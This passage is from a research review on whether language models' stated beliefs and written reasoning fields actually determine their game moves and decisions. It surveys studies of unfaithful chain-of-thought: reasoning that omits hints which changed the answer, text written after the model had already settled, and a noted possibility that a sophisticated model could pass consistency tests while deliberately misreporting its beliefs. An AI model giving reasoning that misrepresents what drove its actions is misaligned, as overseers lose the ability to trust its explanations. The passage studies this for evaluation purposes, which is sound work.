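| Qwen2.5-32B against win-stay/lose-shift | −26.8 (−30.4 to −22.9) | −31.9 (−34.0 to −29.6) |

Turning a loss into a win adds two points, so GPT-5.4's gain as hider amounts to four or five more wins in 50 rounds. It had no clear gain as seeker. Both of its prompts described the same candidate strategies, so that list can't explain the gain. But GPT-5.4 played these matches with its reasoning switched off, so the fields also gave it its only space to work anything out. The gain may come from that space instead of from the questions about the opponent.

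Qwen2.5-32B lost about 13 more rounds per match as seeker and 16 more as hider. If the model had been doing well by alternating, which happened to be perfect against this opponent, writing out an analysis may have disrupted that habit. The study doesn't test this explanation, and it compares runs made at different times with different prompts and output limits. One of the older hider prompts also asked for the opponent's next "hiding action" although the model was the one hiding.

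A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, often chose the wrong response to its own prediction when it played as seeker. In 2,000 decisions against ToM2, its final action always matched its best-action field. That field contained the right response to its forecast in 959 of 1,000 decisions as hider, but only 394 of 1,000 as seeker. A hider should avoid the action it predicts, while a seeker should match it. Since there were only two actions, the model chose the opposite of its prediction in 96% of its decisions as hider and 61% as seeker, so it seems to have favoured avoidance in both roles. The same mistake in Qwen2.5-32B could explain some of its loss as seeker, but not its larger loss as hider.

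The effect of adding the fields follows no simple pattern across model sizes. It lowered the score of Qwen2.5-1.5B as hider by 12 to 23 points against all six opponents. For the 14B model in the same role, the changes ranged from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 21.7. Many of these comparisons also use unmatched runs, so they are better evidence that the effect varies than of how large it is for any one model.

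### Inferring a belief and using one

To find out which step in the chain fails, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 recorded games, with reasoning set to medium. They first tested whether it could do the calculation when the prompt included the opponent's exact rules and the model's own earlier results. The model gave a probability within 0.001 of the true q in 52 of 54 decisions, so it can compute what a ToM opponent will do if it knows the opponent's rules.

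Without the rules, the model had to infer the opponent's belief from the history of play. In 216 decisions from 24 matches, its reports of that belief, b, had a mean squared error of 0.0272, while always guessing 0.5 would have given 0.0126. The root-mean-square errors are about 0.16 and 0.11. A constant guess of 0.5 is hard to beat here because the opponents were rarely confident either way. But in an earlier set of six matches, the reports also did worse than a simple count of the model's past actions, with a mean squared error of 0.027 compared with 0.014 for the count.

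Asking for the opponent's belief did not clearly improve the forecast either. The error in the forecast q was 0.064 when GPT-5.4 reported only q and 0.059 when it also reported the belief b, a difference well within the uncertainty. This is close to a direct test of adding an OpponentPrediction field to a prompt that already asks for MyPrediction, in a model that reasons without being asked to. A small predictor trained for the task reached an error of 0.019 from the same observations, so the history contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted, though the predictor had the advantage of training on many similar games.

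The researchers then put a value of b in the prompt and asked GPT-5.4 for a forecast and an action. They used the same 54 decisions for each source of the value.

| Belief in the prompt | Mean squared error of the forecast | Agreement with the best action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4's own report | 0.043 | 36 of 54 (66.7%) |
| The opponent's true belief | 0.015 | 52 of 54 (96.3%) |

They also measured expected regret, the difference in expected payoff between the best action and the chosen one. If q is 0.7, a seeker earns 0.4 on average by choosing 1 and loses 0.4 by choosing 0, so choosing 0 has a regret of 0.8. True beliefs lowered regret by 0.19 per decision compared with the model's own reports, and by 0.30 compared with shuffled beliefs taken from other games. The model's own reports therefore led to about 0.11 less regret than shuffled beliefs. The reports may have contained some useful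 information even though a constant had a smaller error, but the study gives no confidence interval for the 0.11 difference.

GPT-5.4 clearly used the content of the belief, but the task was not hard because the true belief almost reveals the answer. An opponent who is seeking and expects the model to choose 1 will probably choose 1 too. A model could follow that rule without reasoning more deeply about the opponent.

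Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, found a similar gap in Rock, Paper, Scissors. They ran Hypothetical Minds, the system that scores its guesses about the opponent, with GPT-4o against seven bots that each followed a fixed rule 90% of the time. The system won 74% to 77% of rounds against three of the simpler bots, but did little better than chance against two whose next move depended on whether they had just won, lost or tied. When the researchers described the bot's true rule to it, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven. It did nearly as well when it had to pick the right rule from a list of all seven, so it could evidently test and exploit a rule that it would not have thought of.

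The exception was a bot whose rule took 352 words to describe. The system had trouble applying the rule even with the full description, so a correct statement about the opponent is not always enough for good play.

The system's win rates against the two difficult bots also rose, to 67% and 72%, when the prompt included a hint to check whether the opponent's moves changed after a win, loss or tie. This suggests that a field with a specific question about the opponent may be more useful than one about its general intent. But the designer would need some idea of what to look for, which the researchers had because they knew the bots' rules.

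In card and board games, a belief about hidden information can be compared with the probabilities implied by the opponent's play. Suppose a player in Kuhn poker holds the queen and the opponent, who acts first, bets. Before the bet, the opponent is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. In equilibrium, the first player bets three times as often with a king as with a jack, so the probabilities become one quarter for the jack and three quarters for the king. A player who never updates is off by one quarter, the amount of probability that would have to move from the jack to the king.

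Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, scored three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters in this way across five games. The models' beliefs were off by 0.25 to 0.29 on average. That is better than spreading the probability evenly over every possibility (about 0.35) but worse than never updating the initial probabilities (0.17 to 0.23), although the prompt set out the update in three steps. The reference assumes an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy, so it penalises a correct belief about a bot that always bets. The models were also small, did not use extended reasoning, and stated each belief in a separate call after choosing their move.

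These scores all measure what a model writes, which might be less accurate than its beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* examines this possibility with probes that read beliefs from activations.

### Consistent fields, inaccurate forecasts

Xie and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways to see whether better play would bring better forecasts. One version learned from examples of the right action. Against ToM2, its average score as seeker went up from −13.5 to 2.3, and its average as hider improved by about 13 points to −1.2. Both final scores are close to the zero that random play would earn, so the model may mainly have become harder to exploit.

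A related version also learned to fill in the opponent fields, and it also played better. On six recorded games, its forecast error fell from 0.168 to 0.131, still far above the constant's 0.052. These forecasts came from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens 0 and 1, so they only approximate what it would have written in a field.

Training directly on the true q worked much better. When the prompt named the opponent's type and settings, the error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, well below the constant's error of 0.059. But the model depended on that description, and removing it in a new set of games raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. The researchers then continued the training with the description missing from half the examples. On games without the description, the resulting model had an error of 0.034, compared with 0.049 for a model that had always received it in training. Forecasts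 improved for ToM1 and ToM2 but got worse for ToM0.

Another run used reinforcement learning and rewarded both accurate forecasts and agreement between the fields. After 120 updates, each field agreed with the one before it more than 99% of the time. The model stated a probability, named the action that this probability made more likely, gave the right response to that action and played it. But its forecasts had an error of 0.117, compared with 0.078 for the constant forecast, and they tended to be higher when the true probability was lower. Its average score was −4.4. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from games too unlike the new ones, because all its updates used a single batch of collected play.

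This run shows that consistency does not guarantee good play. Whenever a forecast is on the wrong side of 0.5, a model that responds to it correctly will choose the wrong action. An earlier checkpoint from related training always took the action in its best-action field, yet it scored −26.3 as seeker against ToM0. That score means it won about 12 rounds out of 50, about half as many as it would have won by choosing at random.

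A separate test, on a different trained model, measured whether a belief field affected the action. The researchers placed either the true b or a value from another game at the start of the model's answer and let it continue. The final action differed in 62 of 600 decisions (10.3%). The true beliefs did not lead to better actions on average, and any improvement in the forecasts was too small to distinguish from chance. The field seems to have had some influence on the action, but the test had no control in which an irrelevant number changed, so some of the 62 differences may have nothing to do with beliefs.

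GPT-5.4 did benefit from correct beliefs, but the two tests used different models and prompts, and Xie and colleagues warn against treating them as a matched comparison. They also note that all the results come from one game with two actions, in which a simple reaction and a careful belief often produce the same move. They add that several of the most informative tests used only six matches, that each kind of training used only one random seed, and that the forecasts on recorded games leave out the effect of the model's own actions on the opponent. They would like to see games in which belief-based play and simpler strategies lead to different moves.

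### Intermediate answers in eight games

The GAMEBoT benchmark (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) is a broader but less direct test. It covers Othello, Pong, checkers, tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Texas Hold'em, a negotiation game and Surround, in which each player tries to trap the other with a growing wall. For each game, the prompt contains two or three questions that the model must answer in labelled slots before it moves. A program computes the correct answers from the rules.

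In GAMEBoT's tic-tac-toe questions, for example, the model lists the squares that would immediately win for itself and for its opponent. In the negotiation game, the model calculates how much the opponent's latest offer is worth to itself. Most of the questions are about the position, and none are about what the opponent intends or expects. GAMEBoT therefore tests whether correct intermediate answers are associated with good play, but not whether opponent fields are.

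Seventeen models played each other, with 20 matches per pair in each game. The outcome score runs from −1 for losing everything to 1 for winning everything. The intermediate score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many answers were right, with an adjustment for questions where one answer is much more common. The table shows averages over the eight games for some of the models, all from 2024 or earlier.

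| Model | Intermediate answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | −0.26 |
| Random moves | – | −0.40 |

Models with better intermediate answers usually won more. Across all 17 models, the published averages correlate at about 0.92. But a more capable model tends to do better at both tasks even if its answers have no effect on its moves.

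The relation between intermediate scores and outcomes is weaker within single games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best intermediate score in Pong, at 0.97, but an outcome of only 0.12. It predicted the ball's path correctly but kept trying to centre its paddle on the ball. The game's timing sometimes made this impossible, so the paddle wobbled and missed. In Texas Hold'em, Llama 3.1 70B had a middling intermediate score and lost heavily. When it misread its hand as a stronger one, it sometimes bet all its chips, so it could lose more from one wrong answer than it had gained from many right ones.

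Lin and colleagues also had each model play against itself under different prompts. With the full GAMEBoT prompt, GPT-4o beat its action-only version in 18 of 20 games of tic-tac-toe and 15 of 20 of Connect Four. Against a version told only to think step by step, it won 14 games of tic-tac-toe and 12 of Connect Four. Claude 3.5 Sonnet split its Connect Four games 10 to 10 against the step-by-step version. The GAMEBoT prompts contain expert advice on strategy along with the questions, so even the clear wins don't show that answering the questions helped.

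A later test of reasoning models in Connect Four produced the widest gap between intermediate answers and game results. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-preview drew their series with eight wins each, although DeepSeek-R1's intermediate score was 0.18 and o1-preview's was 0.85. Lin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, after long and hesitant reasoning, often failed to give its intermediate answers in the required form. Its low score therefore reflects missing answers as well as wrong ones, and the model may have worked out many of the answers it didn't record.

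## Whether the chosen move follows from what was written

Checking whether a move fits the reasons written for it requires only the transcript and the rules of the game, so researchers can do this almost anywhere. To score a forecast, however, they must know what the opponent did or was likely to do.

### Four labelled lines in poker

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em with a template of four labelled lines. EQUITY is the model's estimate of its chance of winning the hand. POT_ODDS is the share of the final pot that the model must pay to stay in, so calling a bet of 10 chips with 50 in the pot gives 10 / 60, or 0.167. RULE is copied from the prompt and says to fold if EQUITY is below POT_ODDS, raise if it is more than 0.05 above, and otherwise call. DECISION names the chosen action. The model then gives its official action in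 a machine-readable format.

None of these lines describes the opponent's intent, but because they are numbers and a rule, a program can test whether they agree.

The official action matched the DECISION line about 99% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Reasoner. Wang had also tried a simpler parser that searched free-text reasoning for phrases such as "should raise". It found apparent mismatches in 26% of Haiku's decisions and 22% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's, but most of these were parsing errors. The parser took the last such phrase it found, which could be the wrong one when the reasoning discussed both a call and a raise. With an explicit DECISION line, Gemini's mismatch rate fell to under 2%.

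The 99% result is weak in one respect, because the DECISION line comes just before the official action and the model only has to repeat a word, as it does with MyAction in Strat-Reasoner's template. Making DECISION follow from the three lines above it is harder, and the models did worse at this.

In one logged hand, Haiku wrote an EQUITY of 0.42 and POT_ODDS of 0.167. The threshold for raising was therefore 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217, well below 0.42, but Haiku called, breaking the rule it had just written down. It explained that calling was profitable but that a hand of marginal strength did not justify raising against several opponents. Haiku was right that calling was profitable. With 50 chips in the pot and 10 to call, a call earns 0.42 × 50 − 0.58 × 10 = 15.2 chips on average if nobody bets again.

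Wang compared each decision with the action the same rule gives for a simulated estimate of the true equity. Haiku's choice matched that action in 62% of 1,928 decisions. The table shows what went wrong in the others, where all four lines were readable.

| Source of the disagreement | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Stated equity off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision breaks the stated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
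| Equity close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In 99.5% of the 218 cases where Haiku broke the rule, it played more cautiously than the rule required, calling, checking or folding instead of raising. Wang argues that a model unable to compare two numbers would err both ways, so something else must be overriding the rule. That seems right for hands like the one above, but the rule may explain part of the asymmetry. When nobody has bet, staying in costs nothing, POT_ODDS is zero, and the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning. A player using ordinary poker sense would often break this rule, nearly always by playing more cautiously.

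A second version of the prompt told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the quality of the hand. The share of decisions that broke the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Haiku could therefore apply the rule in many hands where it would not have done so under the first version. Both versions included the RULE line, so its influence on the decision depended on the instructions around it.

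Giving the models the rule without asking for any written steps did not reliably help. With the rule alone, Haiku agreed with the reference in 54.6% of decisions, compared with 53.1% when it had neither the rule nor any reasoning. Gemini's agreement fell from 55.9% to 49.3%. Wang also warns that the four-line template may itself change how a model plays.

The prompt dictated the RULE line, so the fact that Haiku copied it does not show that Haiku had adopted the rule. Haiku's explanation gives a reason for departing from the rule, and that reason may well be the real one. If so, the response is an honest account of the decision, even though its fields contradict each other.

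### A judge for the knowing-doing gap

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model reasons soundly and then acts differently. In their example, Qwen2.5-3B held a three and a ten, wrote that the hand was weak and folding was best, and then raised.

GPT-4.1-mini judged 20 responses from each model, scoring how well the action fitted the reasoning from 0 to 2. In Leduc Hold'em, the averages ranged from 1.53 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.87 for GPT-4.1-mini itself. An average of 1.87 over 20 responses amounts to losing one point on two or three of them.

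To validate the judge, Dai and colleagues had it score 20 responses written in the style of a professional player, and it gave all of them full marks. This shows that the judge recognises clear agreement, but not how often it misses a mismatch or reports one that isn't there, which was the problem with Wang's parser.

The judge also scored whether the reasoning was correct about the facts of the hand. The table lists both scores alongside the chips won or lost over 100 games against a program that plays close to equilibrium.

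| Player in Leduc Hold'em | Facts | Consistency | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 1.68 | −68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on expert reasoning and solver feedback | 1.06 | 1.86 | −34 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.73 | 1.87 | −24 |
| o4-mini | 1.56 | 1.85 | −8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained to consult a poker solver | 1.95 | 1.91 | −3 |

The three players in the middle have almost the same consistency, but their losses range from 8 to 34 chips. Training on expert reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's consistency to the level of much stronger models and made its reasoning sound professional, but barely improved its factual accuracy. A player can follow its own reasoning and still lose if that reasoning misjudges the hand. For instance, GPT-4o called a king and a ten weak and preferred to fold, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning.

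Wang places the gap mainly between the reasoning and the stated decision, rather than between the stated decision and the action. The two studies are compatible, because Dai and colleagues' judge compares all of the reasoning with the action and would count a mismatch at either point. Dai and colleagues' clearest example of a model naming one action and taking another also comes from a much smaller model than any Wang is likely to have used.

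### Best responses to a stated belief

In poker, the right action depends on many things besides the opponent's next move. In simpler games, researchers can apply a stricter test by checking whether the model's move is a best response to its forecast.

An early test by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, used a two-by-two game in which one of the opponent's actions always gives it a higher payoff, so its choice is easy to predict. GPT-4 played under three conditions, with 20 trials for each of four sets of payoffs.

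| What the prompt did | Correct predictions | Correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| Asked only for a move | – | 0–10% |
| Asked for a prediction, then a move | 95–100% | 60–75% |
| Stated the opponent's action | – | 100% |

Asking for a prediction helped a lot, but about three moves in ten still did not follow from it. Fan and colleagues found two kinds of failure. GPT-3.5 mostly ignored its prediction and chose the action with the higher average payoff. GPT-4 more often revised its prediction about the opponent when choosing its move. When the prompt stated the same belief as a fact, GPT-4's move followed from it every time, so GPT-4 could do the calculation. It seems to have relied less on its own earlier answer than on information from the prompt.

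Newer models do much better when they know what kind of opponent they face. Zhang and Sarkar tested four models from 2026 in the number game with choices from 50 to 70 and in three other games. They define a move a as consistent with a stated belief b if

a ∈ BR(b),

where BR(b) includes every action that ties for the highest payoff. If the model names several possible actions b₁, b₂, ... and says how likely each is, the move must instead maximise the expected payoff

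Σ pⱼ u(a, bⱼ),

with the weights pⱼ taken from the model's own words. This second version allows for doubt, provided that the model expresses it. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, extracted the beliefs. It saw only the rules and the reasoning, and had to support every value with a quotation, so it could not adjust a belief to fit the move.

Suppose the prompt says the opponent reasons at level 5. The model should work through 70, 68, 66, 64, 62 and 60, expect 60, and play 58, which earns 58 + 24 = 82 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to stop one step early when opponents reasoned at higher levels, although the individual steps it wrote were nearly always correct. Here it would expect 62 and play 60, which is a best response to its belief but earns only 60 points. Its moves in the number game were exactly right in 49% of trials and within one level in 99%.

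For all four models, the depth of reasoning in the text nearly matched the depth implied by the move at every level from 1 to 10. The table shows the range across models in how often the moves were correct.

| Game | Told the opponent's level | Shown 30 fairly regular past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Number game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction in which both players pay their bids | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Demands on a shared prize | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
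| Ring of five players | 41–87% | 55–66% |

When the models had to infer the opponent's level from past moves, stated and acted depth still tracked each other over most levels, but only if the moves were regular. With noisier histories, the two diverged at every level. The comparison also excludes trials in which the belief or the move matches no single level. Zhang and Sarkar note that confused reasoning is more likely to be excluded this way, so the agreement they report is an upper estimate.

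Some of the models' reasoning contained the equivalent of an OpponentPrediction field, although the prompt didn't ask for it. When inferring from past moves, Sonnet moved correctly 40% of the time if it wrote that the opponent was reasoning about its choice, and 19% of the time if it did not. For DeepSeek v4 Pro, the figures were 21% and 10%. This gives some reason to ask for such predictions, but the models chose when to write these statements, and they may have done so more often in games or histories that were easier to interpret.

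Kingston and colleagues found far less agreement in their games with hidden information. Their models put between 39% and 53% of their probability on a best response to their own stated beliefs, compared with 36% to 38% for choosing at random among the legal actions. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which a near-equilibrium player would vary its action, the model always took the same action, which will sometimes be a best response to its stated beliefs by chance.

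Where the action responded to the position, agreement exceeded chance by 19 percentage points for Qwen and 17 for Mistral, but was 4 points below chance for OLMo. The models were smaller and the games harder than Zhang and Sarkar's, but the method also differed, since the models stated their beliefs in a separate call that did not include the move. A mismatch could mean that the model chose its move without using its belief, or that it used another belief that it never stated.

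### Two tests of a belief asked for separately

The best-response check assumes that the researcher knows what the player wants, but a model might avoid risk or favour fairness even in a game with clear payoffs. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests that don't need this assumption and tried them on medical diagnosis. The model reads a description of a patient and states the probability of a disease. In a separate context, it reads the same description and decides whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer.

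The first test is whether the model's stated belief includes everything its action reveals about the patient. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model states a 30% probability of disease for each of 100 patients. It diagnoses the disease in 40 of them, of whom 20 have it, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 10 have it. Since 30 of the 100 are ill, the stated probability is accurate on average. But half of the diagnosed patients are ill, compared with a sixth of the others. The model gave both groups the same probability, so its decisions draw on information that the stated probability doesn't reflect.

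With a for the action, θ for the patient's true condition and p for the stated probability, the test requires

I(a; θ | p) = 0,

meaning that once p is known, the action provides no further information about the condition.

The second test is whether actions shift with the belief. As the stated probability rises, the model should move towards actions that are worth more when the patient is ill. Let q(a | p) be the share of cases with belief p in which the model takes action a, and let d(a) be how much more that action is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. The total

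Σ q(a | p) d(a)

should then never fall as p rises. The researchers don't need to know the values d(a). They search for any set of values that makes the condition hold, and the model fails only if there is none.

Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, in four medical settings. All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the first test. To judge the size of the failure, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the action together. Adding the action reduced the prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were borderline, and one, Llama on children with fever, failed.

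Asking for the belief in a separate context keeps the question from influencing the action, so the result concerns decisions the model would make anyway. With a template, the stated belief may shape the move, and the model can easily make the two agree. Their agreement would not show that the same belief guides the model when nobody asks for it.

The separation also adds noise. A model that answers 30% in one context might have answered 40% in another and acted on that. Its action would then contain information missing from the stated 30%, and it would fail the first test even if it always acted on the belief it held at the time. This could explain some of the small failures for the strongest models.

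A patient's condition also differs from an opponent's move because it does not depend on what the model is expected to do. The first test could still be useful in games, with the opponent's next move in place of θ. For Gemini's gain from poor predictions in the inspection game, the test would show whether its choices to work or shirk tracked the employer's inspections better than its written predictions did.

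Passing both tests shows only that the actions could have come from a roughly rational agent who held the stated belief. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

### What people do with their own forecasts

Requiring full agreement between a model's stated beliefs and its moves would hold it to a higher standard than people meet. Nyarko and Schotter (2002) asked players of a repeated game to state their beliefs about the opponent. These stated beliefs explained the players' choices better than beliefs the researchers inferred from the opponent's past moves. What people say they believe can therefore help explain how they play.

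Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) reached a less favourable result using 14 games, each played once by every participant. On average, participants failed to play a best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. They seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating a belief than when choosing a move. This resembles the ambiguity in Kingston and colleagues' study, since a player may think about the same position differently depending on which question is asked.

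Asking people to predict others' moves can also change how they play. When Croson (2000) had participants guess what the others would do before choosing, their play moved towards equilibrium, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means less cooperation. Some of the small models in Gunal and colleagues' tournaments changed in the same direction.

Paying people for accurate guesses as well as for their game results lets them hedge. A cautious participant can cooperate and also bet that the other player will defect, so that one payment insures against the loss of the other. Blanco and colleagues (2010) found this to be a minor problem unless the opportunity to hedge was very obvious. An ordinary prompt rewards a model for neither, but Strat-Reasoner's training rewards both the game result and the forecast. This creates a related incentive to choose moves that leave the opponent only one sensible reply,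 because they make MyPrediction easy to get right.

### Stated beliefs in simulated trust games

The match between stated beliefs and behaviour also matters to researchers who use language models as stand-ins for human participants. If a model's stated beliefs predicted how its simulated people would act, a researcher could spot a bad simulation before running it.

Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, used the trust game to test whether models' moves follow from what they write. The first player has $10 and sends some of it to a second player. The amount triples on the way, and the second player decides how much to return. The researchers asked three models how traits such as age, education and openness affect the amount people send. The models then played as the first player, taking the roles of 50 invented people.

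The table shows how well the order in a model's simulated behaviour matched the order it was supposed to follow, for example from the most to the least generous age group. A value of 1 means the orders were the same, 0 means they were unrelated, and −1 means one was the reverse of the other.

| Beliefs in the role-playing prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
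| The model's own stated beliefs | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Slightly altered beliefs | 0.30 | −0.14 | 0.08 |
| Heavily altered beliefs | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

Putting a model's own beliefs in the prompt, which is close to what a template does, made the two Llama models act more consistently with those beliefs and Gemma less so. None of the models reliably followed beliefs that the researchers had altered, even slightly. The Llama models may therefore have matched their own beliefs partly because they already tended to act that way, rather than because the beliefs were in the prompt. These values are rough because many of the traits have only two or three levels to rank.

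The models also had to predict how much they themselves would send, over up to six rounds, to partners who returned a fixed amount. Their errors usually grew the further ahead they predicted. A field such as MyIntent is less prone to these errors if it covers only the current turn.

Behaviour looked more consistent in ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) reports that agents with fair, greedy or selfless beliefs rarely chose strategies that contradicted them. These beliefs come close to describing the behaviour itself, so following them takes less inference than working out what a person's age implies about trust. However, the greedy proposers kept only 60% to 64% of the sum on average, below the study's norm of at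 least 70% for greedy behaviour.

### Agreement without influence, and influence without agreement

A model that chooses its move first can almost always write a forecast to match. In a two-player game with a finite number of actions, every action is a best response to some belief about the opponent, unless another action or a random mix of actions scores higher whatever the opponent does. For example, a model that has already chosen Paper only has to predict Rock. Post-hoc rationalisation by a fluent model would therefore also produce a perfect consistency score.

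Such an invented forecast would be right only by luck, so a forecast that is accurate as well as consistent is better evidence. Even then, the move may not depend on the forecast. Suppose a model playing hide-and-seek against the win-stay/lose-shift program alternates by default and also writes a correct forecast each time. Every move is a best response to an accurate forecast, but the model would make the same moves without the forecasts.

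Consistency is even easier to achieve in some games. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response to any forecast, so a model that always defects scores as fully consistent whatever it writes. Consistency is more informative in games where the best move depends on the forecast and the model has no strong default. Training that rewards agreement between fields makes it less informative, as with the hide-and-seek model, whose fields agreed more than 99% of the time while its forecasts stayed poor. Comparing announced moves with actual ones, as researchers do in simulated crises, has the same limits.

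A move can also be inconsistent with the forecast even though the forecast influenced it. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a model may predict that its partner will cooperate and then cooperate too, which fails the best-response check. But the model may have cooperated in response to its forecast, to keep the cooperation going, and the template has no field for that reason. A model that cooperates by default would produce the same transcript, so distinguishing the two requires changing the forecast and seeing whether the move changes.

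## Removing and altering the written reasoning

To find out whether a piece of text influenced a move, a researcher can keep the prompt and the game history fixed, delete or change the text, and let the model continue from there. With h for the history, c for the original text and c′ for the altered text, the test compares

P(a | h, c) with P(a | h, c′),

the probabilities that the model chooses move a in each case. Only the text differs, so any difference in the probabilities must come from it. Most models choose with some randomness, so the comparison needs many runs of each version.

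### From hints to edits

The first well-known tests altered the prompt rather than the written reasoning. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted hints in multiple-choice prompts, such as making A the correct option in every worked example. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model often left the hint out of its written reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues found the same in 2025 with models trained to reason at length.

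Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated this test on three small models. In at least 80% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, the reasoning didn't mention the hint. They argue that such reasoning may be incomplete and still affect the answer. When they replaced it with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. Sampling more explanations made the models more likely to mention some hints. One model mentioned a professor's suggestion at least once in 16 attempts in nearly 90% of cases, but extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the formatting.

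A template makes such omissions almost certain. For example, if a model tends to choose whichever move is labelled A, none of Strat-Reasoner's five fields has a place to report this.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for similar problems without planting anything. They asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether an Indian river lies south of an Argentinian salt flat and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question, citing the hemispheres, but often answered no to the second as well, arguing that the comparison makes no sense across continents. By a deliberately strict criterion, 13.5% of GPT-4o mini's pairs showed this kind of pattern, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that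 the wording may have changed which facts a model recalled, so the pattern does not prove that the answer came first. A similar check in a game would involve swapping the labels of the moves and testing whether the model changes the opponent's stated intent to justify the same label.

Editing a model's written reasoning goes back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut the reasoning short at different points, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with dots. Cutting it short changed fewer than 10% of the answers on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% on algebra problems. Replacing it with dots gave no advantage over answering directly, and reworded reasoning worked about as well as the original, so where reasoning helped, the benefit seems to have come from its content.

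That model was older and wrote about four sentences per question, but the variation between tasks has persisted. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasoning of nine newer models with internal signs that the model had settled on an answer. When the two didn't match, the model had most often already settled and kept writing. Replacing the text of those later steps left accuracy essentially unchanged. Fields that a model fills in after long free-form reasoning could easily be text of this kind, written after the model has settled on its answer.

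### Edits to structured fields

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, come closest to testing a template. In each task, their 12 models had to fill in a structure that fully determined the answer, and then give the answer. In chemistry grading, for example, the model marked each rubric item true or false, and the weighted items added up to the grade. The researchers then changed an entry and asked for the answer again.

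The table shows how often the answer matched the model's own structure and how often it matched both that structure and the edited one. He and colleagues train Qwen3-4B in Strat-Reasoner, but Somov and colleagues switched its reasoning mode off.

| Task | What the researchers edited | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Rubric entries | 92% → 68% | 83% → 70% |
| Checking claims | Answers to sub-questions | 84% → 65% | 45% → 10% |
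| Checking statements against a table | A database query | 29% → 21% | 66% → 56% |
| Predicting a program's output | A variable's value at one step | 48% → 16% | 74% → 16% |

The consistency checks in the previous section measure only the first number in each pair. The drop is largest for the bigger model on program outputs, probably because it can work out the output from the code without the steps it wrote down. The models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one.

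Telling the models to give the edited structure priority had mixed effects. Training on examples that followed the edits worked better in some tasks. It raised Qwen3-8B's second figure from 52% to 73% in grading. In claim checking, the figure stayed near 30%, even though the model's accuracy rose from 63% to 92%. Handing the structure to a program that computed the answer removed most of the gap, usually leaving less than three percentage points. The model then only had to copy the structure, so this confirms the value of a separate decision step more than it shows that the model relies on its own fields.

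In a game, OpponentIntent could have a weaker influence than the written reasoning in these tasks, because it rarely determines the best move the way a rubric determines a grade. But its influence could also be stronger, because when the opponent's cards are hidden, nothing in the prompt flatly contradicts an edited intent. An edited rubric contradicts the student's answer, which is still in the prompt, and a model might reasonably rely on the answer instead.

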